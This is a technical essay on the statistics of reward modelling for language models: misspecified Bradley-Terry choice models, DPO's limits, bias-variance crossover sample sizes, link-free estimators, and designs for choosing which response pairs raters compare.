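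The angle makes the problem look larger than it is. If the features varied equally in every direction, an angle of 63° would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order. The actual figure is 12%, so much of the error lies in directions along which responses rarely differ. Another approach sorts raters into groups and fits a model to each group. It also beat standard training when it used two groups, but it did worse with three or five groups than with two.

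### Freedman's objection

Statisticians have a standard adjustment for error bars when the model may be wrong. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, sets it out. In large samples, the variance of the MLE around its limit is

B⁻¹ M B⁻¹ / n,

where B is the expected curvature of the log likelihood for one comparison and M is the variance of its gradient. B and M are equal if the model is right, and the formula reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information. Because M sits between two copies of B⁻¹, statisticians call this the sandwich estimator.

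The statistician David Freedman objected to the widespread use of the sandwich estimator in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, an essay included in a collection of his work (Collier, Sekhon and Stark, 2009). He argued that if the model is nearly right, the ordinary error bars are nearly right too. If the model is badly wrong, the estimator may correct the variance, but it ignores bias, and the parameters are probably meaningless. Breheny quotes him asking why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

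Suppose raters make 30,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs in the cycle. The fitted probability that A beats B will be about 50%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, but the true probability is 60%. The sandwich formula gives the same standard error as the ordinary one, because its matrices B and M are equal when the fitted probabilities are all one half. One of White's tests for misspecification checks for a difference between these matrices, so it would also miss this cycle. A developer could find it easily by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair, provided that raters compare the same pairs many times.

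Other statisticians reply that a best approximation can be worth estimating if the analyst is clear about what it approximates. Andreas Buja argues that the slopes in a misspecified regression are properties of the whole data distribution, including how often each input occurs. Szpiro, Rice and Lumley (2010), in *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator*, derive the sandwich formula from Bayesian principles and use the derivation to clarify what the regression estimates when the true relationship isn't a straight line. Freedman himself allowed that such parameters might serve as descriptive statistics.

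Breheny's example shows that a misspecified model can be good for some uses and bad for others. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to data from a skewed one, the estimates of the mean and variance are still consistent, but the fitted distribution has no skew. Similarly, with a free score for each response, the pseudo-true reward preserves average win rates against the sampling policy but can get individual pairs wrong. This reward is useful to a developer who wants responses that usually beat the current policy's, but much less useful for predicting a particular comparison or for ranking responses after the policy has changed.

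This reply justifies the estimate only as a description of one dataset. The original efficiency theorem still doesn't apply, because it concerns variance around true scores, which don't exist here. An estimator with smaller variance gets closer to the pseudo-true reward, which helps only if that reward is close to what the developer wants.

### Reward and policy classes that are too narrow

Misspecification can also occur when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. True scores then exist, but the reward model or policy may be unable to represent them. A larger network can fix this, but no reward model that gives each response a single score can represent a preference cycle.

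Direct preference optimization (DPO) provides an example. It trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by reversing the formula for the best policy under the penalty for moving away from the initial one. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

penalty weight × log(policy's probability / initial probability),

plus a constant for each prompt. DPO treats this expression as the score and minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The method is sound if the policy can represent every possible distribution over responses. Real language models can't, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

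*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express, again weighting each pair by how often raters compare it. The paper illustrates the danger with three responses, here called X, Y and Z, whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for X, Y and Z are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, so all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes X more likely relative to Z and makes Y less likely relative to Z by the same factor.

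Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between X and Z. Raters prefer X by a score gap of 1, and DPO matches that gap. The policy's structure then forces Y's implied score to be 1 below Z's, although Y is the best response. The table gives the policy's probabilities with unlimited data and a penalty weight of 1. The last row is for two-stage training, in which the developer first fits a reward model that can represent the true scores.

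| Training | X | Y | Z | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons X–Z | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Two-stage training | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the lopsided comparisons, DPO leaves the policy worse than before training, even though every label comes from a true Bradley-Terry model. Balancing the comparisons makes the policy better than the initial one, but still worse than the one from two-stage training. In the limit, two-stage training gives the same result for any mix of pairs that links all three responses, because a well-specified reward model recovers the true scores from any such mix. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding variables to DPO so that it can represent rewards outside the policy's range. In tests on language models, their version matched held-out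 human preferences better than DPO did.

Two-stage training has the corresponding weakness when the reward model can't represent the true scores. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two-stage training with DPO, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true scores but the policy model can't represent the best policy, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better. In the reverse case, DPO finds the best policy and two-stage training may not. If both models are too limited, either method can do better.

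The second case is plausible in practice, because developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters while its largest policy had 175 billion. Their analysis, like that of Gopalan and colleagues, assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. To see whether the choice model is also wrong, a developer could train a preference model of the same size as the reward model on the same comparisons. If the preference model predicts held-out choices clearly better than the reward model does, a larger reward model may not close the gap.

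## At what sample size a wrong choice model starts to matter

A misspecified reward model converges to the pseudo-true reward, which may differ from the reward the developer wants. When comparisons are limited, random error can be much larger than this difference. A method with a small permanent bias may then score responses more accurately than one that would be exactly right with unlimited data.

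### The crossover sample size

Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance. More comparisons reduce the variance roughly in proportion to 1/n, but they don't reduce a bias that comes from a wrong model. Suppose the Bradley-Terry MLE has bias b and variance v/n, while a more flexible method has no bias and a larger variance, v'/n. Their errors are equal when

b² + v/n = v'/n,

which gives the crossover sample size

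n* = (v' − v) / b².

The biased method has lower mean squared error until the number of comparisons reaches n* = (v' − v)/b², after which the unbiased method does better. Here b is the bias, and v/n and v'/n are the variances of the biased and unbiased methods with n comparisons. If v = 1, v' = 2 and b = 0.05, then n* is 400 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Mean squared error, biased method | Mean squared error, unbiased method |
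|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| 400 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0002 |

With a bias of 0.01, the crossover moves to 10,000 samples. So the asymptotically correct method can be the worse choice at realistic sample sizes, even if it would be much better on a larger dataset.

Switching to the unbiased method too early at most doubles the mean squared error here, because v' is twice v. Keeping the biased method too long can multiply the error by any amount, and the factor is already 13 at 10,000 comparisons. But the extra error from keeping it never exceeds b², or 0.0025, so a developer who can accept a bias of 0.05 loses little either way.

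The Bradley-Terry model reduces variance by pooling comparisons. Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C and A with C equally often, and the developer wants the score gap between A and C. A flexible method could use only the direct comparisons of A and C. The Bradley-Terry MLE also uses the route through B, which cuts the variance by about a third but adds a bias if the odds don't multiply as the model requires. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. The large-sample formulas give these crossovers:

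| True chance that A beats C | Comparisons per pair at the crossover |
|---|---|
| 68% | 3,900 |
| 67% | 1,200 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 40% | 10 |

The last row is the preference cycle from the previous section, and the formulas are only rough at such a small sample size. The first two rows show that a slightly wrong choice model can be the better option even with thousands of comparisons.

The crossover comes later when there are many parameters. If a developer trains the 4,096 weights of a last layer and the average curvature is 0.2, the classical variance of a score gap is about 20,000/n. A method with twice that variance would overtake the MLE at about 2 million comparisons if the bias in the gaps is typically 0.1, and at about 82,000 if it is 0.5. HelpSteer3 has 40,500 comparisons, fewer than either figure, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs, far more than both. These figures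 are rough, because the classical formula understates the variance at about ten comparisons per weight, as in HelpSteer3, and early stopping lowers the variance but adds its own bias.

### Small amounts of contamination

A slight departure from the assumed model can also reverse a ranking of methods based only on variance. Huber traces the study of robustness to a dispute about how to measure spread. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient when errors are normally distributed. John Tukey later considered data in which a small fraction of the errors have three times the usual standard deviation. The root-mean-square deviation loses its advantage once that fraction passes 0.2%.

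Fisher correctly proved that the standard deviation is a more efficient estimate of spread than the mean absolute deviation when data are exactly normal, but most people's data are less clean. According to Huber, contamination of 1% to 10% is typical of real data. In Tukey's model, the mean absolute deviation is 44% more efficient than the standard deviation at 1% contamination and about twice as efficient at 5%.

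Huber also points out that 1% contamination has different effects in samples of 10 and 1,000. A sample of 10 has a 90% chance of containing no contaminated observations, while a sample of 1,000 contains about ten. If the contamination is mostly in one direction, the resulting bias eventually outweighs the random error as the sample grows, which makes the median the better choice asymptotically. Huber says the random error usually matters more at practical sample sizes. For example, if 1% of the observations come from a distribution shifted upward by three standard deviations, the mean has more than twice the median's bias but still has the smaller mean squared error below about 700 observations.

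Careless raters cause a similar problem. Suppose raters toss a coin for 1% of their answers and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited direct comparisons, a true gap of 5 would be estimated as 4.44, and a true gap of 1 as 0.99. The bias exceeds the standard error after about 280 comparisons of the pair for the larger gap and about 37,000 for the smaller one. Careless answers therefore bias the estimated gap most when the better response almost always wins.

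### Biases too small for a test to detect

A developer doesn't know b, so can't calculate n*. They could instead test the choice model and switch to a flexible method if it fails. Huber notes that standard goodness-of-fit tests can barely detect deviations of order 1/√n. The bias at the crossover, √((v' − v)/n), is of the same order, so the flexible method becomes better at about the sample size where a test starts to have a chance of detecting the problem.

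The test usually detects the bias only well past the crossover, the sample size at which the two methods have equal mean squared error. Suppose the test rejects the Bradley-Terry model when the two estimates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of their difference. When the MLE is efficient under the assumed model, the variance of the difference is (v' − v)/n in large samples. The bias at the crossover therefore equals one standard error, and the test detects it only 17% of the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about eight times as many comparisons. At that sample size, if v = 1 and v' = 2, the biased method's mean squared error is more than four times the unbiased method's.

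A model that passes the test may therefore still be the worse choice. Huber recommends diagnostics and better modelling for large deviations, and robust methods to guard against those too small to detect.

### What weaker assumptions cost

Guarding against a wrong choice model can require little extra data when the task is to rank a fixed list of items. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies algorithms that choose each comparison after seeing earlier results. The paper's own algorithm ranks items by average win rate, which requires no assumptions about the pattern of preferences. It compares each item with random opponents and stops once the item's place in the ranking is clear.

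A link function is the rule, such as the logistic function, that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the link function reduces the number of comparisons an algorithm needs by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no preference is close to unanimous.

That condition is important for language models, because in many pairs one response is strongly preferred. The lower bound for algorithms that know the link contains a constant of 0.16 if every preference lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if every preference lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The same formula gives about 0.000008 when preferences range from 1% to 99%, so the theorem then allows a very large reduction in comparisons from knowing the link. If the better item always wins, sorting finds the best of m items in on the order of m log m comparisons, while the win-counting algorithm needs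 on the order of m² log m.

Heckel and colleagues also ran simulations in which the goal was to find the best of ten items. They compared win counting with an algorithm built for the Bradley-Terry model and another that relies on weaker consistency conditions. When the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, win counting did as well or better unless some preferences were close to unanimous. They then replaced a growing fraction of the preference probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. Win counting kept finding the best item, while the other two failed much more often and used many more comparisons.

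This is a severe test for the affected pairs, since a random number can reverse a strong preference. It also favors the winning algorithm, because "best" means the highest average win rate, which the algorithm estimates.

This robustness doesn't require choosing comparisons adaptively. Heckel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that counting wins on randomly chosen pairs finds the best of m items with order m log m / Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the difference between the two highest average win rates. The result holds under any choice model.

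Reward models can't simply count wins, because most responses appear in only one comparison. They have to learn a score function, and weaker assumptions can then increase the amount of data needed by much more than they do when counting wins. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) reviews results from econometrics, where researchers have studied unknown link functions since the 1970s. For linear scores with a fixed number of features, the rates are as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

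| What the method assumes | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| A known link function | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| One unknown link function for all pairs | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Only that raters usually prefer the higher-scoring response | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |

The sign estimator in the previous section belongs in the last row. For methods in the second row, an unknown link may raise the variance but doesn't change the rate. The variance also depends on the method, and Kallus notes that the classic ranking-based estimator generally has a larger variance than the best possible estimator for an unknown link.

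With a slower convergence rate, the crossover occurs at a much larger sample size. Suppose the biased method's mean squared error is b² + 1/n and the sign-based method's is n^(−2/3), with both constants set to 1 for illustration. The crossover is then at about 7,400 comparisons instead of 400 for a bias of 0.05, and at nearly a million instead of 10,000 for a bias of 0.01. A developer would need either a large dataset or a badly wrong choice model to justify the last row on accuracy alone.

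The statisticians Xiao-Li Meng and Xianchao Xie warn that more data can make an estimator worse if the estimator doesn't follow a principled method such as maximum likelihood. In an abstract that Gelman quotes in *Xiao-Li Meng and Xianchao Xie rethink asymptotics*, they call this vulnerability "almost a necessary price" for the robustness of some methods.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 direct comparisons of A and C, which are closely matched, so the variance of the estimated gap is 0.04. Ten comparisons of A with B and ten of B with C provide a second estimate, with a variance of 0.8. Taking the simple average of the two estimates raises the variance to 0.21, about five times that of the direct estimate alone. The MLE gives the second estimate little weight, so the variance of the combined estimate falls slightly, to 0.038.

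### Methods that leave the link unspecified

A wrong link distorts the sizes of score gaps. In one of the links that Kallus tests, raters choose the better response 56% of the time when its score is 1 higher, and 94% of the time when it is 2 higher. A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to each case would give gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, turning a doubling of the true gap into an elevenfold increase. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, a Bradley-Terry model trained only on comparisons of A with B and B with C would predict that raters choose A over C 62% of the time, when they would actually do so 94% of the time.

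Kallus's methods learn the link together with the policy. Like DPO, they derive each response's implied score from the policy's own probabilities. DPO assumes a logistic function turns the gap between two implied scores into a choice probability, while Kallus assumes only that some increasing function does. One of the methods, OSPO, fits a smooth curve to raters' choices as a function of the implied gap, then uses the curve in place of the logistic function. Kallus proves that errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy's error.

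Another version ranks comparisons against each other, so it doesn't need to estimate the link. The goal is to give a larger implied gap to comparisons the second response won than to those the first response won. This version's guarantee is much weaker than OSPO's when the policy class is very flexible. In one case Kallus works out, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and as n^(−1/12) for the ranking method. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for the ranking method.

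Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences with 1,000 comparisons, ten possible responses and a small neural network as the policy, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link moved away from the logistic function, DPO got worse and OSPO stayed best throughout. A practical form of the ranking method also got worse, because it uses a logistic loss. In this experiment, OSPO's protection did not visibly worsen its results at 1,000 comparisons, although its theory describes the limit of large samples.

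The language-model experiment is less decisive. Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts, using a larger Skywork reward model as the true reward and simulating the raters' choices. DPO again got worse as the link departed from the logistic function, and the new methods held up better. Of the new methods, OSPO was noisy and the practical ranking method was the most stable. Kallus made only four runs and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because the simulation set the link, the experiment can't show how far real raters' choices depart from the logistic link, or how much a developer would gain from the new methods.

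*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating the link. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, then asks raters to compare batches of outputs from the old and new policies. If the new policy wins the majority vote, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The vote depends only on whether the chance of winning is above one half, so the method needs only a smooth, symmetric link that increases with the score gap.

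Batches are necessary because the policy with the higher average score can lose most single comparisons. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first policy wins 52% of single comparisons. If large batches are compared by their average scores, which are close to 1 and 1.5, the second policy wins 62% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch accurately.

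The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With N comparisons in each round, one term of the bound shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Another term is proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of policy parameters and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that term stays above 1 until about 8 billion rounds for a policy with 8 billion parameters. The theorem also guarantees only that the policy approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help but a better policy may still exist. Zhang and Ying report that their experiments show robustness to a wrong link.

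Both approaches still assume that one link applies to every comparison and that choices depend only on a difference in scores. They therefore can't represent preference cycles or, in general, a population whose members have different scores. In the theorems, Kallus also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy within the allowed distance from the initial one. If it doesn't, each new method converges to its own best approximation, and these may differ.

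### Choosing a method without knowing the bias

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) can still be a reasonable choice when the model may be wrong. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, judge an estimator by its worst expected error over possible departures from the model, with a larger penalty for larger departures. Under squared error, they prove that the MLE remains asymptotically optimal if the analyst places no other restriction on how the model might be wrong, or trusts only its predictions for the means of certain sample averages. If the analyst also trusts other predictions, such as how much those averages vary, the best estimator is an adjusted version of the MLE.

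This is compatible with the crossover formula, which assumes that the flexible method has no bias. If its bias is b', the crossover becomes

n* = (v' − v) / (b² − b'²),

and there is no crossover unless b' is smaller in size than b. A developer therefore needs some reason to think that the flexible method is less wrong, beyond a suspicion that the Bradley-Terry model is imperfect. The result of Andrews and colleagues is also a limit theorem, and it assumes that a true parameter exists even when the model is wrong. In reward modelling, the developer has to decide what the true scores mean before applying it.

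The developer can avoid estimating either bias by training both methods on the available data and testing them on held-out comparisons. If the two models disagree about which response is better in 10% of pairs, a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy is two standard errors with about 4,000 held-out comparisons. Repeating the test with models trained on a quarter and then half of the data shows whether the flexible method is catching up. If it is, a developer who plans to collect much more data may prefer it even if it is still slightly behind.

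## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Most of the methods so far take the comparisons as given, but a developer who is still buying labels can also choose which pairs of responses the raters see. This choice may matter more than the choice of method, because better coverage helped more in the minimax bounds than any new estimator could. Several ways of choosing pairs have been proved optimal, each under its own definition of "optimal".

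### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

Statisticians call a plan for collecting data a design. If the reward is linear, each comparison adds

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix. Here x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and p is the probability that raters prefer the first response. An optimal design makes the total matrix as large as possible in some stated sense.

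A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of the estimated score gap among the candidate pairs. Suppose some pairs differ only in length and others only in accuracy, by the same amount, and raters are equally consistent on both. If 90 of 100 comparisons concern length, the determinant is proportional to 90 × 10, or 900. An even split raises it to 2,500 and cuts the larger variance to a fifth, and it is optimal under both criteria. In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the same designs are optimal under both criteria in ordinary linear regression.

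In the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative comparisons depend on the weights the developer is trying to learn. With one feature and a true weight of 1, a comparison is most informative when the feature difference is 2.4, at which raters choose the better response 92% of the time. This comparison provides about 7.5 times as much information as one with a difference of 0.5. Labels for the closer pair are less predictable, but the weight has little effect on them because the feature difference is small. If the true weight is 3, a difference of 2.4 produces a score gap of 7.2. Raters almost always agree, and the comparison provides only 9% of the information that the best pair for that weight would.

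### The straight-line warning

Huber shows what can go wrong in the simplest design problem, where an analyst fits a straight line and can choose where on a segment to take measurements. The optimal design for an exactly straight relationship puts every measurement at the two ends, but it can do worse than an even spread if the true relationship is slightly curved.

Suppose the segment runs from −1 to 1, the analyst takes 100 measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true curve is a straight line plus 0.2x². The table gives the fitted line's average squared error over the segment.

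| Source of error | Measurements at the ends | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Curvature | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.035 | 0.024 |

Spreading the measurements evenly gives about a third less error than taking them all at the two ends. Yet a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the curvature in the evenly spread data only 9% of the time. Measurements at the two ends could never reveal the curvature, because a straight line fits any two points.

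The statisticians George Box and Norman Draper observed in 1959 that when a design has to control both noise and bias, the best one is usually close to the one that minimises bias alone. Huber later made the comparison in a minimax sense and found a range of curvatures too slight to detect but large enough for the even spread to do better. In the example, this range starts at a coefficient of about 0.12.

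In reward modelling, the ends of the segment correspond to pairs of responses with very different features. If the true score isn't quite linear in the hidden state, a reward model fitted only to such pairs may be inaccurate for all the pairs in between. When the linear model is wrong, the fitted reward depends on which pairs raters compare, so choosing extreme pairs can add bias as well as reduce variance.

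An optimal design is also fragile to bad labels. In ordinary regression with many features, it places the same number of observations at each corner of a simplex, which has one more corner than there are features. With 4,096 features and ten observations per corner, there are about 41,000 observations, and Huber's formula implies that five bad ones at the same corner can ruin the fit.

### PILAF

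Preference learning has its own design problem, because the developer wants a good policy, not just accurate weights. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) propose a way to sample responses for new comparisons to improve a partly trained policy. As in DPO, a response's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made it.

Half the time, the method draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one response from an optimistic variant of the policy and one from a conservative variant:

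optimistic probability ∝ current probability × exp(implied score)

conservative probability ∝ current probability × exp(−implied score)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a response that training has made 1,000 times more likely has an implied score of 0.69. The optimistic variant doubles the response's weight, and the conservative variant halves it.

The mixture corrects a mismatch between the training loss and the developer's goal. For a pair whose true and implied gaps are close, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the error in the gap times p(1 − p). The gradient of the true objective contains the error without that factor, so the loss pays too little attention to lopsided pairs. The correction needed is 1/(p(1 − p)), which for an implied gap z equals

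2 + e^z + e^(−z).

The constant 2 comes from pairs drawn from the current policy, and the exponentials come from pairs drawn from the two variants. The ratio of pairs with an implied gap of 3 to pairs with no gap is 5.5 times as high as under ordinary sampling.

Feng and colleagues prove that with this sampling, the gradient of the expected loss points in the direction that most improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that, in the limit, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most about a constant times d/n, whatever the true rewards are. These results show that the method fits its goal, but not how it compares with the best alternative design.

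In a small example, another design has a lower asymptotic variance. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, the initial policy writes them equally often, and the penalty weight is 1. The policy has a single adjustable weight, which multiplies the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The best policy writes the responses 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the policy is already close to that, each comparison of two different responses provides the following information about the weight:

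| Sampling rule | Information per comparison |
|---|---|
| Both responses from the policy | 0.25 |
| PILAF's theoretical rule | 0.28 |
| Always the responses scoring 0 and 2 | 0.42 |

Always comparing the extremes is the most efficient rule here, but Huber warns about this design. If the middle response actually scored 1.8, these comparisons would never show it.

The proofs assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some setting of the policy's parameters expresses the true reward exactly, and that the number of comparisons, n, grows while the number of parameters, d, stays fixed. For a policy with 8 billion parameters and one comparison for each of 161,000 prompts, d/n is about 50,000, so the bound on the shortfall is too large to be useful. The practical version also departs from the theory by replacing the normalising factors with 1, omitting the weights that the proofs attach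 to each prompt, and applying the two variants one token at a time. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

Feng and colleagues tested this version on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the same model scored the final policies. In the table, the objective is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best-of-8 method generates eight responses and compares the one with the highest implied score to the one with the lowest.

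| Sampling rule | Objective, new labels once per round | Objective, new labels at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the best objective value in both settings. When the developer collected labels in rounds, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. These results support the method when the labels come from a known Bradley-Terry rater. Real raters, however, may depart from that model most on the lopsided pairs that PILAF favors.

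### Settled pairs and near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly with as few labels as possible. They argue that D- and G-optimality suit this goal poorly because both depend on the widths of the confidence intervals, not their locations. Suppose the interval for one pair's score gap runs from 1 to 5 and another pair's runs from −0.2 to 0.6. A G-optimal design would try to narrow the wider interval, although the order of that pair is already clear. Another label could settle the order of the second pair, whose interval still includes zero.

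The design criterion minimises the largest ratio of an estimated gap's variance to the square of the true gap. Since the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm starts with a warm-up sample and works in rounds, dropping pairs once their estimated gaps are clearly different from zero. It collects a fresh label for every query in the main rounds, because the confidence bound in the proof holds only if earlier answers don't influence which pairs raters see.

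A simpler greedy version always asks about the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval on one side − size of the estimated gap.

In one example, d pairs each depend on a separate feature. One pair is a near-tie with a gap of ε, and the rest have gaps of 1. A method based on G-optimality needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and the greedy version needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels against 200. The example favors the greedy method because no pair provides information about another. Most of the saving comes from not labeling every pair as many times as the near-tie.

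Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in their label count is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant includes 1/(8κ), where κ is p(1 − p) and p is the probability that the higher-scored response wins in the pair with the largest score gap in the pool. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when some pairs are very lopsided. The value of 1/(8κ) is 0.64 for a largest gap of 1, 2.8 for a gap of 3, 19 for a gap of 5 and about 2,750 for a gap of 10.

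The other terms are larger at realistic sizes. For a last layer with 4,096 weights and a pool of 40,500 pairs, the warm-up formula requires more than 500 billion labels at 95% confidence, even if every pair is a near-tie. For Zhao and Jun's simulation, with 15 features and 100 pairs, it requires more than 6 million labels. They ran a practical version with 75 warm-up labels instead, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

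In a simulation with 100 pairs, that version still settled the order of more pairs than any of five other methods, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Sixty of the pairs were easy and 40 were hard, and the hard ones shared a single direction in feature space. The worst method always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap, so it kept collecting labels on the hard pairs and gained little information about other directions.

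On real data, Zhao and Jun tested only the greedy version. They trained a linear layer on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using HH-RLHF comparisons in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy method had the best accuracy on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved more slowly, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up. When the trained models picked the best of eight new responses, two independent reward models also scored the greedy method's picks higher on average, though some confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

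PILAF shows raters more lopsided pairs, while Zhao and Jun look for near-ties. The rules conflict because PILAF is designed to raise the policy's expected reward, while Zhao and Jun's rule is designed to order every pair. A developer has to decide on the goal before a proof of optimality can help choose between the rules.

### Two experiments with opposite headlines

Two studies tested active selection, in which an algorithm chooses pairs using what it has learned so far, during language model training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that its method needed less than a tenth of the usual number of labels.

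| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Gemma, with 9 billion parameters |
| Data | 10,000 pairs per setting, from two public datasets | 200,000 varied prompts |
| Raters | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Training | Online DPO, without a reward model | Reward model and policy updated together |
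| Active rule | Prompts with high entropy, then pairs with the largest implied score gap | Pairs on which 100 reward estimates disagree most |
| Main baseline | Random pairs from the current policy | Random pairs from the initial policy |

Oh and colleagues measured how often a rater preferred the trained policy's responses to the initial policy's, and ran each setting with three random seeds. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of their 27 settings, including all six with GPT-5 models as raters. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and the full GPT-5 as the rater, the win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, which was no better than before training.

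The ten settings in which active selection did better are only weak evidence in its favor. In five, it led by 3 percentage points or less. In the other five, win rates under random selection had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more across seeds, because some runs failed badly. Active selection sometimes prevented such failures. For Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection and hardly changed under active selection.

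Each cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. If human labels cost a dollar or more, active selection could save enough to cover the extra computing, but only if it reduced the number of labels needed. The experiments, as Oh and colleagues note, tested only one active selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods:

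- Offline: the initial policy writes all the responses. The developer then trains a reward model on the choices and uses it to train the policy.
- Periodic: the developer repeats this process after every 400 batches of 64 choices, with the latest policy writing the new responses.
- Online: the current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them at random. Both models are then updated after every batch.
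- Information-directed: the process is the same as online training, except that an algorithm chooses which two of the 16 responses to compare.

The last method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which gives a slightly different score. For every pair of responses, each network predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first, and the method selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and the pair is probably a real tie. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which networks are wrong.

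Information-directed training used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The same simulated rater made all the choices and judged the final responses.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs

The tenfold saving combines the benefits of online training and choosing pairs. Offline training uses only responses from the initial policy, while online training keeps collecting comparisons of responses from the improving policy. The online method also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed. Sampling from the current policy therefore accounts for only part of the difference between offline and online training.

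Comparing online with information-directed training comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing pairs. The two methods differ in how they choose pairs and in the shape of the reward model's final layers, and Asghari and colleagues found that changing those layers didn't help the other methods. Their graph shows a further improvement from choosing the pairs, but they don't state how many labels online training alone needed. The newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also concludes that online training helps but doesn't match information-directed training.

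The two savings multiply, so the size of each depends on a missing number: how many choices online training alone would need to match the offline result. If it needed 50,000, online training would account for a factor of 4 and the choice of pairs for a factor of 2.5. If it needed 100,000, the factors would be 2 and 5. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

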